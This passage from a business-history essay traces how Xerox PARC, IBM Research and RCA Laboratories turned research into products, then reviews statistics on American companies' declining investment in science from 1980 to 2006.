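Ethernet connected the Altos with a single cable. A computer with something to send waited until the cable was quiet and then sent a short packet of data marked with an address. If two computers sent at once, the packets collided, and each machine waited a random time before trying again, because two machines that waited equally long would collide again. With eight possible delays to pick from, the chance of another collision falls to one in eight. Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs took about a year to make this reliable. The Altos also used the network to report their own faulty memory chips, and one researcher learned of a fault in his machine only when a repairman arrived to fix it.

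PARC's graphical interface let people work by pointing at things on the screen. Douglas Engelbart had invented the mouse at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in the 1960s, and Larry Tesler of PARC set out to prove that it was a bad idea. He spent an hour teaching people who had never used a computer to edit text with cursor keys, then gave them a mouse. After a few minutes they stopped using the keys. Diana Merry programmed the first overlapping windows in 1973 because the Alto's screen was too small to show several documents side by side.

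Kay's group designed the programming language Smalltalk for children. A Smalltalk program consists of objects that hold data and respond to messages from other objects. For example, a window can move when it receives a message to do so. This approach influenced many later languages, but by 1980 Smalltalk had become too complicated for children.

### The laser printer reaches the sales force

Gary Starkweather had the idea for the laser printer at Xerox's older laboratory near Rochester. A copier projects an image of a page onto a light-sensitive drum, and powdered ink sticks to the drum in the same pattern. Starkweather wanted to use a laser to draw the page on the drum from computer data, without an original. His manager thought nobody in Rochester would listen and asked Goldman to move Starkweather to Palo Alto. By 1973 Starkweather and Ron Rider had a printer that printed pages sent from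 the Altos over Ethernet.

Getting Xerox to sell the laser printer took another four years. In 1972 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory invited bids for five of them. The responsible Xerox executive, whose background was in accounting, refused to bid because Xerox might lose $150,000 if the printers needed repairs as often as copiers did, although early evidence already suggested that printing caused much less wear. A few PARC researchers then bought used copiers from Xerox's own copier division, removed the optics and returned them for credit, and installed lasers in the copiers. They built several dozen such printers for universities and other parts of Xerox.

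In 1974 a committee at headquarters was about to choose another Xerox design over PARC's laser printer. The competing design displayed text on a special television tube and focused it onto the drum. Goldman heard of this on a Monday and flew the vice presidents for planning and marketing to California that night. He showed them the laser printer at work and had them back for the committee's meeting on Wednesday morning. The committee chose the laser printer, but the company insisted on building it into a new line of copiers instead of an existing one, so customers had to wait until 1977.

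The laser printer sold very well. It was a fast machine for organisations that printed a great deal, and Xerox already had salespeople who visited them and technicians who could repair its copiers. Xerox made most of its copier profit on supplies and page charges, so it earned more when customers printed more. Preimesberger's *Xerox PARC Research Center Looks Back on 40 Years of Invention* reports that laser printing became a multibillion-dollar business for the company.

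### From the Alto to the Star

By 1976 Xerox staff were using about 200 Altos. PARC proposed a version for mass production, the Alto III, and Xerox turned it down on 18 August. Xerox had no organisation for turning PARC's prototypes into products until that year. The researcher Warren Teitelman said that he and his colleagues had assumed somebody would pick up their work.

In 1977, PARC's staff put on an elaborate demonstration in Florida for Xerox managers from around the world. It impressed them, but no product followed quickly. That year a new Xerox division in Dallas was selling a word processor that worked without a network, and senior executives resisted products that used PARC's more advanced ideas. Tesler spent much of his last year at PARC carrying a portable computer called the Notetaker from one Xerox office to another. Executives talked of buying 20,000, but each sent him on to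 somebody else, and the executives never all met together.

Xerox finally introduced the Star in 1981. It had more polished versions of the Alto's mouse, windows and network, and Xerox sold it as part of a complete office system. The Star alone cost $16,995, and Chesbrough and Rosenbloom say a system for three people cost more than $100,000. The Register (2013) gives a similar total, with about $75,000 for a first system and $16,000 for each additional machine, and reports that Xerox made about 25,000 systems. IBM introduced its personal computer that August at a small fraction of the price.

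### Why the printer succeeded and the Star did not

Xerox sold both products through its direct sales force, which visited large companies. This suited a printer that one department would buy and hundreds of people would use. But personal computers were spreading through dealers, where a small firm or a single manager could buy one and add a printer later. Xerox had no comparable way to reach those buyers.

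The Star's price made this worse. At the prices The Register gives, a system for three users would cost about $36,000 per user, because only three people shared the expense of the network and printer. With 20 users, the cost would fall to about $19,000 each. The Star therefore made most sense for a large office that bought many at once, before it knew whether its staff would like them. Customers also could not add other companies' equipment or software to the Star, whereas independent firms were soon producing both for IBM's computer.

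The printer reached customers five years after the first prototype. The Star came out eight years after the first Alto, when cheaper computers were already on sale. Had Xerox sold the Alto III in 1976, it might also have been too expensive. PARC's own staff had doubts about some of the parts. Researcher David Thornburg remembered a repair room with a shoebox for working mice and a 50-gallon drum for broken ones.

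The printer and the personal computer both had rivals inside Xerox. Goldman won the argument over the printer in two days because a single committee was choosing between two ways to make the same product. The personal computer needed agreement from many executives, some of whose divisions had competing products to protect. PARC's researchers did not help their own case. Richard Shoup, who worked there in the 1970s, said the rest of the company saw them as antisocial eggheads and that some of the researchers encouraged the impression that they were "above the rest of the company".

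Kay thought PARC had made a mistake of its own. He had expected to replace the Altos every three years with machines ten times as fast. After 1976 there was no money for this, and instead of starting new research, the researchers tried to get Xerox to sell what they already had. Their next powerful machine, the Dorado, arrived in 1979, and some staff still did not have one in 1984.

### What Apple took from its visit

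In the popular story, Steve Jobs of Apple visited PARC in late 1979, saw windows and a mouse for the first time, and had his engineers copy them for the Lisa and Macintosh computers. Stanford University's *The Xerox PARC Visit* compares this to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Even IEEE Spectrum traced the idea for the Lisa to the visit.

Apple's engineers visited PARC by invitation. Xerox's investment arm bought 100,000 Apple shares at $10.50 each, on the condition that Jobs be invited to a demonstration, and Apple made two visits in 1979. PARC had never kept the Alto entirely secret. Living Computers, a computer museum, reports that PARC showed it to about 2,000 people in 1975.

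Apple had also already begun work of its own. Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project, knew PARC's work before Jobs did. In *GUI Discussion*, Raskin writes that the Macintosh became an official project in September 1979, before Jobs saw the demonstration. In Stanford University's interview *Jef Raskin on PARC and the Macintosh*, he confirmed that he had wanted the visit to convince Jobs that the technology was important. Raskin had an interest in showing that the Macintosh began with him, but the Los Angeles Times' *The truth about Steve Jobs and Xerox PARC* (2011) supports him on the timing. It reports that Apple already had its own graphical display, though its engineers kept running into problems that PARC had solved. The programmer Bill Atkinson said seeing a solution had "empowered" him to invent his own.

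Apple's machines also differed from what Jobs saw. Atkinson recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Memories of Lisa* that his team went far beyond PARC's interface and improved many details by testing them with users. In *GUI Discussion*, Horn, who worked at both companies, calls the Macintosh "a different beast" from the Xerox systems. Tesler moved to Apple in July 1980, and The Register counts 15 Xerox staff who joined Apple after Jobs's visit. In a lecture that the blogger RM transcribed, Tesler said Xerox had influenced Apple a lot, but perhaps less than some people think.

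The people who recalled the demonstration have reputations at stake, and the journalist Michael Hiltzik warned in a 2026 column that their accounts contradict one another. But they agree that Apple got proof from PARC that a graphical interface could work, along with several people who knew how to build one. A competitor can gain a great deal in this way without copying any code.

### Thirty-five companies

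Other researchers left to start companies. In *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, the economist Henry Chesbrough surveyed 35 firms that took technology and at least one researcher from Xerox's laboratories over the 20 years from 1979. Xerox made little attempt to control the earliest ones. It later set up its own venture fund, Xerox Technology Ventures, and in the 1990s tried to keep only the firms that fitted its strategy. Some of the 35 also raised money from outside venture capitalists. Chesbrough found that companies with chief executives from inside Xerox did worse, while those with more venture investors on their boards did better. Good investors may have picked the better companies, so this does not prove that their advice made the difference.

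Chesbrough and Rosenbloom examined six of the firms closely:

| Company | What it took from Xerox | How it did business | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | Ethernet | Sold network cards for IBM personal computers through independent resellers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Adobe | Software for describing a printed page | Licensed it to makers of computers and printers | Worth over $15 billion in June 2000 |
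| SynOptics | Faster Ethernet | Used IBM wiring that customers already had | Commercial success |
| Documentum | Ideas for managing documents | Wrote software for customers' existing computers | Worth $323 million after its first day of trading in 1996 |
| Metaphor | Database searches for non-programmers | Sold complete systems through its own sales force | IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
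| LiveWorks | Linked electronic whiteboards | Sold complete systems, partly through Xerox's sales force | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |

Xerox was worth roughly $13 billion in June 2000, so 3Com and Adobe together were worth about two and a half times as much as the company that had paid for their founders' research. The comparison overstates the spin-offs' success because technology shares were near the top of a boom and 3Com had bought other businesses, including the one that made the Palm hand-held computer.

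Adobe's founders, John Warnock and Charles Geschke, had first tried to persuade Xerox to publish its page-description software as an open standard. Robert Adams, the head of the printing division, objected that he could not see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. After more than a year of argument, Warnock and Geschke left. Their first plan was also to sell complete publishing systems, including hardware, which would have required a sales and repair force like Xerox's. Jobs told them that Apple wanted only the software. They refused at first but later agreed to license it, and licensing became Adobe's business.

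Chesbrough and Rosenbloom concluded that a technology's commercial value depends on its business model, meaning the plan for who will buy it, how they will pay and who else must contribute. Xerox judged PARC's inventions by the plan that had worked for copiers, which was to sell complete systems, built on its own technology, through its own salespeople. The laser printer fitted that plan. The spin-offs 3Com, Adobe and SynOptics succeeded after abandoning the copier plan, while Metaphor and LiveWorks changed little and failed. Xerox licensed Ethernet to Metcalfe for only $1,000 because it wanted DEC and others to adopt the network so that they could connect to its printers. It didn't consider what Ethernet might be worth to a company that sold no printers.

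The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but thin. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose the six companies to illustrate different approaches, not to represent all 35, and they warn against calling a business model good merely because the company succeeded. David Liddle, a founder of Metaphor, argued that he had to build the whole system because nobody sold packaged software of that kind when he started. Documentum made many of its early sales through Xerox's sales force and did well, so the sales force was not always the problem.

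### Did Xerox fumble the future?

*Fumbling the Future* (1988), by Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander, gave the harsh verdict on Xerox its name. The book describes how Xerox invented the first personal computer and then ignored it. Its case rests on the years between the first Alto and the Star, when Xerox had a working machine, hundreds of satisfied users and almost no competition.

IEEE Spectrum judged the finances more favourably in 1985, reporting that profits from the laser printer had repaid the cost of PARC's first decade with interest. Hiltzik's history of the laboratory, *Dealers of Lightning* (1999), also defends Xerox on these grounds, and *A History of Silicon Valley* says the company earned its money back many times over. Spectrum published no accounts, but the claim is easy to believe because PARC had only about 350 staff in 1985 and the printer arrived early enough to limit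 the cost of waiting. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar spent in 1970 had to bring in only $1.95 by 1977 to break even.

Both verdicts can be right, since Xerox may have recovered everything it spent on PARC and still missed a far larger profit from personal computers. But the share prices of Apple, Adobe and 3Com don't measure that missed profit. To earn it, Xerox would have had to sell cheap machines through dealers and let other companies supply much of the software, all while an antitrust settlement was forcing it to license its copier patents, IBM and Kodak were taking its large-copier customers, and Japanese companies were selling small copiers.

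Kay, Tesler and several other researchers left PARC in 1980 or soon after. Taylor left in 1983, followed by a group that included Thacker and Lampson. Before Tesler left, he tried to convince Taylor that there were clever people at Apple too. Taylor told him to hire them. Tesler replied that there were hundreds, all over the place, and decided at that moment to leave.

### PARC sells its research

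In the 1990s PARC still worked on ideas that had little to do with copying. Mark Weiser, its chief technologist, told strategy+business, "We didn't go short term." Xerox put some of the ideas it could not use into small companies that it mostly owned.

In January 2002 Xerox made PARC a separate subsidiary that could sell research to other companies. When Xerox announced the plan, David Farber, a telecommunications professor who had worked for the company, predicted trouble. He told the Los Angeles Times that every laboratory supported by several companies had fallen apart (*Xerox to Spin Off Research Center*). Bellcore was a recent example; its seven owners had sold it a few years earlier.

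PARC reduced that risk by selling separate projects to clients in different fields, among them Fujitsu, Samsung and Motorola, while Xerox remained a customer. *PARC*, a Xerox blog post, describes the best projects as those in which PARC and a client developed something together. Managers also put business staff in the laboratories to help researchers look for uses early, according to ABC News' *Xerox's Research Arm Now a Business, Execs Say*. Sophie Vandebroek, Xerox's chief engineer, said in eWeek's *Xeroxs Tech Revolution* that about 85 per cent of research across the company was on projects that managers hoped to bring to market within three years. PARC continued this way for 21 years, but a client who pays for a project usually wants to know in advance what it is for. Kay, by contrast, remembered having ten years of "blank-check funding" at PARC.

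In April 2023, Xerox announced that it would donate PARC to SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, to concentrate on printing, digital and IT services (Xerox, 2023). It kept a preferred research agreement with SRI, so it could still commission work. About 150 employees moved, according to Quartz's *Two innovation powerhouses in Silicon Valley are joining forces*. That was fewer than half the number PARC had in 1985. SRI, where Engelbart had invented the mouse, later made PARC the basis of a new division called Future Concepts.

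## IBM and RCA: central laboratories asked to prove their commercial worth

Xerox gave PARC freedom but had trouble using its inventions. International Business Machines (IBM) and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) also kept central laboratories apart from their product divisions, but both laboratories came under pressure to show their worth to the company. IBM Research began to share projects with the divisions, and it survived when IBM nearly failed. RCA's laboratory promoted its own technology for a home video player, and RCA lost more than half a billion dollars on the product.

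### Scientists without time clocks

IBM opened its first full research laboratory in 1945 after a quarrel with Howard Aiken, a Harvard graduate student it had helped to build the Mark I, then the world's largest electromechanical computer. Aiken left IBM's part out of his press release. According to MIT Technology Review's *Into the Big Blue Yonder*, Thomas Watson, who ran IBM, was furious and set up a laboratory in a former fraternity house near Columbia University to build a better machine. IBM dates its separate research division to 1956 and the division's headquarters at Yorktown Heights, north of New York City, to 1961. Emanuel Piore, the first full-time director, got rid of the time clocks and let researchers dress as they pleased, while IBM's salesmen wore blue suits and white shirts.

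IBM could afford this because it dominated the computer market. The National Academies' *Industrial Laboratories and Research in Condensed-Matter and Materials Physics* attributes the funding of most of the great corporate laboratories to market dominance. Watson's son and successor raised research and development spending from about 15 per cent of net income in the 1940s to 50 per cent in the 1960s.

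Headquarters paid for the whole research budget, so researchers did not need to please a product group. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who joined in 1970, recalls that he and many colleagues knew little about IBM's products or how customers used them. The division's motto was "famous for its science and technology and vital to IBM", but a physicist who had worked there said it was "perfectly OK to excel in one" of the two.

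### Gomory's joint programmes

Ralph Gomory, a mathematician who ran the division from 1970 to 1986, already had some experience of customers' problems. In the early 1960s he and a colleague, Paul Gilmore, visited paper mills that cut large rolls into the widths their customers ordered. According to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*, their method for wasting less paper won a major prize in 1963.

A Bell Labs researcher told Anderson and Butler that AT&T, as a monopoly, had believed in getting "a lot of good people in one place", where they could solve problems as they came up. Gomory, who titled a 1987 lecture "Dominant Science Does Not Mean Dominant Product", thought a laboratory also had to move its results into products. In *Thinking About Science*, an annotated list of his writings, he said that doing so quickly and reliably was often a laboratory's greatest challenge.

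Gomory also distinguished two ways in which products improve. In the "ladder", a scientific advance leads step by step to something new, as physics led to the transistor. In the "cycle", engineers keep improving an existing product, one generation after another. *Making Big Gains from Small Steps*, Fortune's 1990 profile of Gomory, reports his view that American companies were the best at the ladder but had lost ground to Japan by neglecting the cycle. Researchers who want to contribute to the cycle need to know what the engineers are planning for the next version.

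IBM's product divisions complained that they were contributing to research and getting no immediate benefit from it. Frederich and Andrews explain in *Innovation* that IBM responded in the 1970s with joint programmes. Headquarters now supplied only part of the research budget, and the laboratory had to get the rest from the divisions. Each year a division set aside money for its joint programme, and Research matched it dollar for dollar. The two sides agreed on the goals. Some of the division's employees worked in the laboratory and directed projects there, while researchers often moved their offices to a factory or development site. If the product later had quality problems, IBM could call in the researchers who had worked on it.

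Suppose a project costs $2 million and would save one division $1.3 million and the rest of IBM $1 million. IBM would gain $300,000, but the division would not pay $2 million to save $1.3 million. With matching funds the division pays only $1 million, so it agrees to the project. Matching can therefore get a project funded when other divisions share the benefit. But if the other divisions would save nothing, the first division would still agree, and IBM would lose $700,000. The arrangement works only if the research managers refuse to match funds for projects that benefit no other division and are not worth their full cost.

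*IBM Technology Transfer Cases* summarises a 1979 study in which Cohen and colleagues compared 18 IBM projects, only some of which had moved from research to profitable use. The most important factor on their list was whether the researchers fully understood the main technology before handing it on. A laboratory eager to please a division might be tempted to skip that step.

Wladawsky-Berger credits Gomory with changing the culture in the late 1970s. He says researchers had thought marketers and developers were "dumb", but came to see them as colleagues. Wladawsky-Berger left Research for product development in 1985. Others at IBM gave much of the credit for the idea of joint programmes to James McGroddy, a physicist who had also worked in the manufacturing divisions.

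### Agreeing on the wrong chip

A joint programme could also fail because both partners were wrong. IBM made much of its money from mainframes, large central computers that used bipolar transistors. These transistors were very fast but drew so much power that engineers could fit relatively few on a chip and had to link many chips in elaborate ceramic modules. The alternative, CMOS, pairs transistors so that very little current flows except when they switch. CMOS transistors were slower at first, but engineers could pack far more of them onto a chip, and each new generation was faster and cheaper.

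IBM Research and the manufacturing divisions worked together on bipolar transistors at East Fishkill, New York, and on the modules that held the chips. Praveen Chaudhari, a former vice president for science at IBM Research, thought joint programmes had generally served IBM very well. But the American Institute of Physics' *IBM Cuts Research in Physical Sciences at Yorktown Heights and Almaden* (1993) reports him as saying that Research had not always anticipated falling demand for a technology. This happened with the bipolar and packaging programmes, which followed the wishes of an internal customer that was too confident about mainframes.

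IBM was also slow to use some of its laboratory's better ideas. John Cocke and others had developed RISC, a way to make processors faster by giving them a small set of simple instructions, and other IBM researchers had invented the relational database, which stores information in linked tables. Both ideas stayed in development for years while Oracle, Hewlett-Packard and Sun built businesses on them. Cocke was forgiving, saying that management had "a goose that was laying golden eggs", which made it hard to proceed with anything that competed with the mainframe.

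IBM's scientists disagreed about how much Research was to blame. One who had just left its laboratory in San Jose, California, described "groupthink", in which research leaders told their bosses what they thought the bosses wanted to hear. McGroddy called this "incredible" and listed seven areas, including RISC, in which Research had opposed the rest of the company and eventually changed its course. Wladawsky-Berger says that engineers in the research and development laboratories had spent several years designing CMOS mainframe processors before IBM needed them, and he believes this saved the company. Both men were defending an organisation they had helped to run, but IBM did move its mainframes to CMOS, and it could hardly have done so as quickly without earlier work.

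### Two Nobel Prizes from Zurich

IBM's small Zurich laboratory had 30 to 40 physicists. Two of them, Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics for the scanning tunnelling microscope. It holds a sharp metal tip so close to a surface that electrons tunnel across the gap, a quantum effect. The current increases roughly tenfold when the gap narrows by a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom. As the tip moves across the surface, the microscope raises and lowers it to keep the current constant, and a record of those movements gives a picture of individual atoms.

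Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller won the 1987 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering a ceramic that loses all electrical resistance at about 30 degrees above absolute zero. The previous record was about 23 degrees. Other scientists soon found related ceramics that lose their resistance at much higher temperatures.

IBM used the microscope in its own research. John Boland, for example, used it to study how manufacturing conditions affect the thin silicon in flat screens. IBM was making such screens with Toshiba, and the screens helped IBM build a strong position in laptops. The superconductors led to a research consortium with AT&T and MIT, but to no major IBM product. Most of the benefit from both discoveries went to scientists and companies elsewhere. IBM also gained prestige, which helps with hiring, and it had spent little on the work. When the cuts came, they affected Zurich less than the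 American laboratories.

### The crisis of 1992 and 1993

IBM lost almost $5 billion in 1992 and about $8 billion in 1993, as customers moved from mainframes to smaller machines. It cut its total staff by about a fifth over the two years. McGroddy, by then director of research, expected a new chief executive, who might see Research as an ivory tower, so he prepared a report on what it had contributed. Louis Gerstner took over on 1 April 1993 and asked his senior executives to describe their operations. Research was the first to reply, and Gerstner made the laboratory at Yorktown Heights his first visit outside headquarters. After a five-hour tour, he told McGroddy that while on AT&T's board he had watched Bell Labs struggle to help its parent company, and he thanked McGroddy for not leaving him with the same problem. Gerstner admitted in 1996 that he had considered dividing the laboratory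 among the business groups.

Over two years McGroddy cut about $120 million, or 22 per cent, from the central laboratory's annual budget of roughly $550 million. In the same period Gerstner cut nearly $2 billion, or almost 40 per cent, from IBM's total research and development budget of $5.1 billion. The laboratory therefore lost a smaller share of its budget than development did.

IBM cut basic physics more deeply than the laboratory as a whole. It planned to reduce the number of physicists doing physics from about 330 to perhaps 220 in 1993 alone, through early retirement, departures and transfers to other work. Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician known for fractals, was among those expected to leave. One eminent physicist complained that a younger colleague now had to do "software slavery". IBM had already closed its laboratory for gallium arsenide, a rival to silicon, because silicon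 had improved faster than expected. It also gave up speculative projects such as detecting neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. McGroddy limited what he called "disconnected research", basic science unrelated to IBM's products, to 3 per cent of research spending, which would have been about $13 million a year on the reduced budget.

McGroddy also created a new research area called Services, Applications and Solutions, where scientists worked directly on customers' problems. MIT Technology Review dates it to the spring of 1992, while Frederich and Andrews date it to 1993. Bell Labs was moving from physics toward software and services at about the same time, so IBM's mistakes alone cannot explain the change.

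### Everyone needs a story

IBM's researchers could still do basic research, but a research manager told Anderson and Butler that each of them now needed a "story" about how the work could eventually help the company, however distant the benefit. Charles Bennett had one for his work on quantum computing, but some of his colleagues could not come up with one. New recruits also needed a story, and the manager admitted that this was "a game to be played to some extent".

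Bernard Meyerson's work shows that IBM's official decisions could be a poor guide to a project's commercial value. He had found how to grow thin layers of silicon and germanium at temperatures up to 400 degrees lower than other scientists thought necessary. The lower heat kept the layers from mixing, and the transistors he made from them set speed records for silicon. When IBM officially dropped this research, Meyerson and a few sympathetic managers continued it with borrowed equipment. The technology later went into chips for mobile phones and networks, and in 1999 IBM expected $1 billion in sales from it in 2001. Gerstner liked to cite Meyerson as proof that unusual ideas could survive at IBM, even though Meyerson had continued this work against the company's decision.

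Paul Horn, who became director in 1996, shortened the motto to "vital to IBM's future success". Cherry Murray of Bell Labs said that IBM had lost half its physics researchers and that "what you had is gone". Jerry Woodall, who had left for a university, thought managers had eliminated nearly all curiosity-driven research. John Armstrong, who had been McGroddy's boss, replied that nobody scorned Intel or Motorola for never having had serious research. By 1999 the division again had about 3,000 staff, in eight laboratories, and a larger budget than before the cuts. Horn estimated that its technologies brought in as much as $25 billion a year, nearly a third of IBM's revenue. This estimate was generous, since those products also needed developers, factories and salespeople.

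Under Horn, IBM also licensed its technology to competitors, according to MIT Technology Review's *Old Dogs Can Learn New Tricks* (2001). Horn told eWeek, in *IBM's R&D Work as One*, that every IBM product began as a joint effort between Research and a product division. Wladawsky-Berger (2007) quotes an interview in which Horn said his proudest accomplishment was opening the laboratory to customers.

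IBM still has a central research division in 2026. The division lost some internal customers when IBM sold its disk-drive business in 2002 and its chip factories in 2015, though it still does chip research. Arvind Krishna ran the division for five years before becoming IBM's chief executive in 2020, so research managers can still reach the top of the company. Quantum computing is now one of the division's best-known programmes. IBM put a small quantum computer online for outside users in 2016 and now rents out much larger ones, more than two decades after Bennett's colleagues asked what his work might do for the company.

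### RCA's VideoDisc

RCA paid for its laboratory mainly with royalties. David Sarnoff, who built the company, opened RCA Laboratories near Princeton, New Jersey, in 1942 and for years gave it whatever it asked for. RCA controlled a large pool of radio patents and made other manufacturers license all of them, even if they needed only a few. After the government challenged this practice in the 1950s, RCA stopped imposing it on American companies and sold licences to Japanese ones, and that income helped to support the laboratory into the 1980s.

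Royalties protected RCA's laboratory from the product divisions, much as the levy on telephone bills had protected Bell Labs. But telephone customers paid the same bill whichever inventions the network used. RCA's licensing income depended on its patents, so the laboratory had a reason to prefer products that used as many of its own inventions as possible.

Suppose RCA can choose between two designs. The laboratory's own design would earn $40 million in sales profit and $20 million in royalties, and a design that relies on outside technology would earn $70 million in sales profit and no royalties. RCA should choose the second, which would earn $10 million more. A laboratory that gets credit only for royalties will argue for its own design, and its scientists may sincerely believe their design is also the better product.

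The historian Margaret Graham began studying RCA from the inside in 1976. Her book *RCA and the VideoDisc* (1986) describes how the company spent some two decades trying to develop a home video player, with groups working on rival designs that used holograms, magnetic tape and discs. Sarnoff had once forced the divisions to support colour television, but he left no successor who could do the same for the video player. Graham found that the central laboratory pushed its own technology partly to secure its funding, which worsened the competition among the divisions. The laboratory also failed to win the cooperation of several divisions it needed, because they had received little technical help from it over the years and often turned to RCA's Japanese licensees instead.

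RCA chose the laboratory's disc, which looked like a gramophone record. A stylus ran along a very fine groove and detected electrical changes that the player turned into pictures and sound. The player went on sale in 1981 but could not record. By then RCA had been selling Japanese video recorders under its own name for four years. These could play films and tape television programmes, and RCA's dealers had helped make them popular.

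RCA stopped making its videodisc player in 1984, after selling roughly half a million and losing about $1,000 on each. The total loss of about $500 million was close to what IBM spent on its entire research division in a year at the start of the 1990s. General Electric bought RCA in 1986 and gave the laboratory to SRI, the institute that later took over PARC.

The laboratory's enthusiasm was only one cause of this failure. RCA's executives had also spent heavily on trying to compete with IBM in computers and on unrelated businesses, and they had neglected to modernise the factories that made consumer products. A better-equipped RCA might have got the disc to market before the recorders arrived.

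### Who could say no

An IBM division that doubted a project could refuse to fund its half. RCA's divisions did not fund their laboratory, so they had no such veto and could show their doubts only by cooperating poorly. IBM's researchers also had to deal with the consequences when a product went wrong in the factory, so they had more reason to admit a weakness early.

IBM nonetheless made mistakes of RCA's kind. It built a very expensive ring at East Fishkill, with heavy involvement from Research, to produce X-rays for printing finer patterns on chips. Improvements in ordinary optical methods made it unnecessary for the time being, and in 1993 Horn conceded that IBM had no current plans to use it for any specific product. Requiring a story from every researcher may also have favored the best storytellers. Gerstner himself decided to keep the laboratory together largely because McGroddy made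 a good impression on their first day.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because it involves only two companies, and IBM was far larger than RCA and had more time to recover from its mistakes. Most of the people who praised the joint programmes had managed them or built careers on them. Graham had unusual access to RCA's laboratory and headquarters, but her research there ended before the disc went on sale, and one failed product cannot show how the laboratory usually operated.

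General Electric's experience suggests that IBM was also wise to leave half of the joint money with Research. In 1986 GE made its scientists get all their project money from the business units. One scientist told Anderson and Butler that his first manager had never visited a business in thirty years, but that people now went twice a week. But when Jeffrey Immelt became chief executive in 2001, he thought the laboratory was doing "too much short-term stuff", and GE began to pay for longer projects from corporate funds again.

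## What the statistics show about the retreat from corporate science

*The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) uses the records of thousands of listed American companies from 1980 to 2006 to examine whether companies in general were doing less science, which the histories of a few famous laboratories cannot show. Over those years the companies published less science and took out more patents, and investors came to value a company's science less.

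### Counting papers and patents

The sample has 4,608 companies that reported spending on research and development (R&D) and held at least one patent. Companies rarely publish separate figures for research and for development, so the economists used papers in scientific journals as a measure of research and patents as a measure of technical knowledge closer to a product. They searched the author addresses in a large index of journals and found 452,297 papers with at least one author at a company in the sample. Only 55 per cent of the companies had published anything.

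Among those that had, the average number of papers a year fell by about 60 per cent over the period, while the average number of patents in the sample roughly doubled. Part of the fall in papers occurred because many companies that joined the stock market in these years did little science, which would have lowered the average even if no older company had changed. The economists therefore also followed each company over time, allowing for changes in its sales and R&D spending.

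| Papers compared | Approximate change per decade |
|---|---|
| All publishing companies, including the effect of newcomers | −38% |
| The same companies, each followed over time | −20% |
| Companies already publishing by 1985, followed over time | −25% |
| The same early publishers, in the most influential quarter of journals | −35% |
| All publishing companies, in the least influential quarter of journals | −2% (not clearly different from zero) |

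A typical company among the early publishers went from about 19 papers a year to about 14 a decade later. The decline was steepest in influential journals. The contrast is weaker when quality is measured by citations, with the number of papers in the most cited quarter falling by about 14 per cent a decade and the number in the least cited quarter by 8 per cent.

Paper counts are a rough measure. They include papers on which a company's employee was one author among many from universities, and they leave out research that a company kept secret or paid a university to do. They also don't separate basic research from applied, a distinction that Arora and colleagues mostly avoided because it is hard to draw in practice. This sample also leaves out companies that never listed their shares.

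### What investors and buyers paid for science

Companies might have published less because science had become less useful to them or because it had become more expensive to do. To separate these explanations, the economists examined how the value of companies' existing science had changed. A higher cost of research should raise that value and a lower benefit should reduce it, just as existing houses gain value when building costs rise and lose it when fewer people want to live in the town.

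They measured existing science by adding up a company's papers, weighted by citations, with older papers losing 15 per cent of their weight each year. Then they estimated how the company's market value moved with this total, allowing for its patents, R&D, sales and assets. For the early publishers, 1 per cent more science initially went with 0.06 per cent more market value. The average company in this group was worth $4,224 million and had the equivalent of 286 papers, so one more paper went with an extra

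0.06 × 4,224 ÷ 286 = 0.89 million dollars.

A decade later, the 0.06 had fallen to 0.02, and the value of a paper had fallen to about $295,000. Because existing science had lost value, the economists concluded that the benefits of research had fallen by more than its costs had risen. These are correlations, however, and a company that published well in 1980 may have had other strengths that faded at the same time.

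Takeover prices are a second test, because they reflect what managers would pay for another company's science. In a sample of 26,884 takeovers, a target with 1 per cent more published science sold for about 0.17 per cent more between 1985 and 1997, other things being equal. From 1998 to 2007 there was no clear premium. A target with 1 per cent more patents sold for 0.07 per cent more in both periods. Only 836 of the targets had published anything, so the result for science depends on about 3 per cent of the deals. The result for patents is more secure. It is also better evidence that patents kept their value than the main stock-market estimates, in which patents added no clear value to begin with.

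Managers also changed how they treated scientists from the companies they acquired. In the three years after a takeover between 1997 and 2004, these scientists published about a third less. Earlier takeovers had no such effect.

Companies still used science, however. A growing share of their patents' citations went to scientific journals, and the average age of the cited papers stayed at about ten years, so inventors were not relying only on old discoveries. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, compared patents to the golden eggs, which companies still wanted, and scientific ability to the goose, which they no longer wanted to feed. Most of the science that patents cited came from outside the company, so a company could depend on science as much as ever and have less reason to produce its own.

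### Secrecy and patents

Perhaps companies kept doing research but stopped publishing it. In 1989, for example, IBM began requiring its scientists to earn between a quarter and a half of their performance "points" through patents. Its annual papers fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its annual patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

Arora and colleagues doubt that such changes explain most of the fall. A company worried about secrets should hold back applied papers first, but the fall was largest in influential journals, which probably carry more basic research. They admit that a company can safely publish an applied result once it has applied for a patent, which weakens this argument. Takeover prices are a further reason for doubt, because a buyer that needed a target's science would pay for it even if it planned to publish nothing.

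Spending figures are better evidence because they do not depend on publication. According to Arora and colleagues' 2019 review of American innovation, research fell from about 30 per cent of American business R&D in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* reports that it was about a fifth of the $337 billion that businesses invested in 2018. The exact shares are uncertain because companies decide what to call research. But total research spending barely grew between 1990 and 2010, while development spending kept rising.

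### When rivals use the research

Businesses still funded about 43 per cent of all American research in 2017, so many of them must find it worthwhile. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, tested whether research is worthwhile to a company depending on who uses the results. They linked about 800,000 papers by listed American manufacturers to patents granted between 1980 and 2015. They counted a citation in the company's own patents as internal use and a citation in another company's patents as a spillover to a rival. Spillovers got more weight the more the two companies' product lines overlapped.

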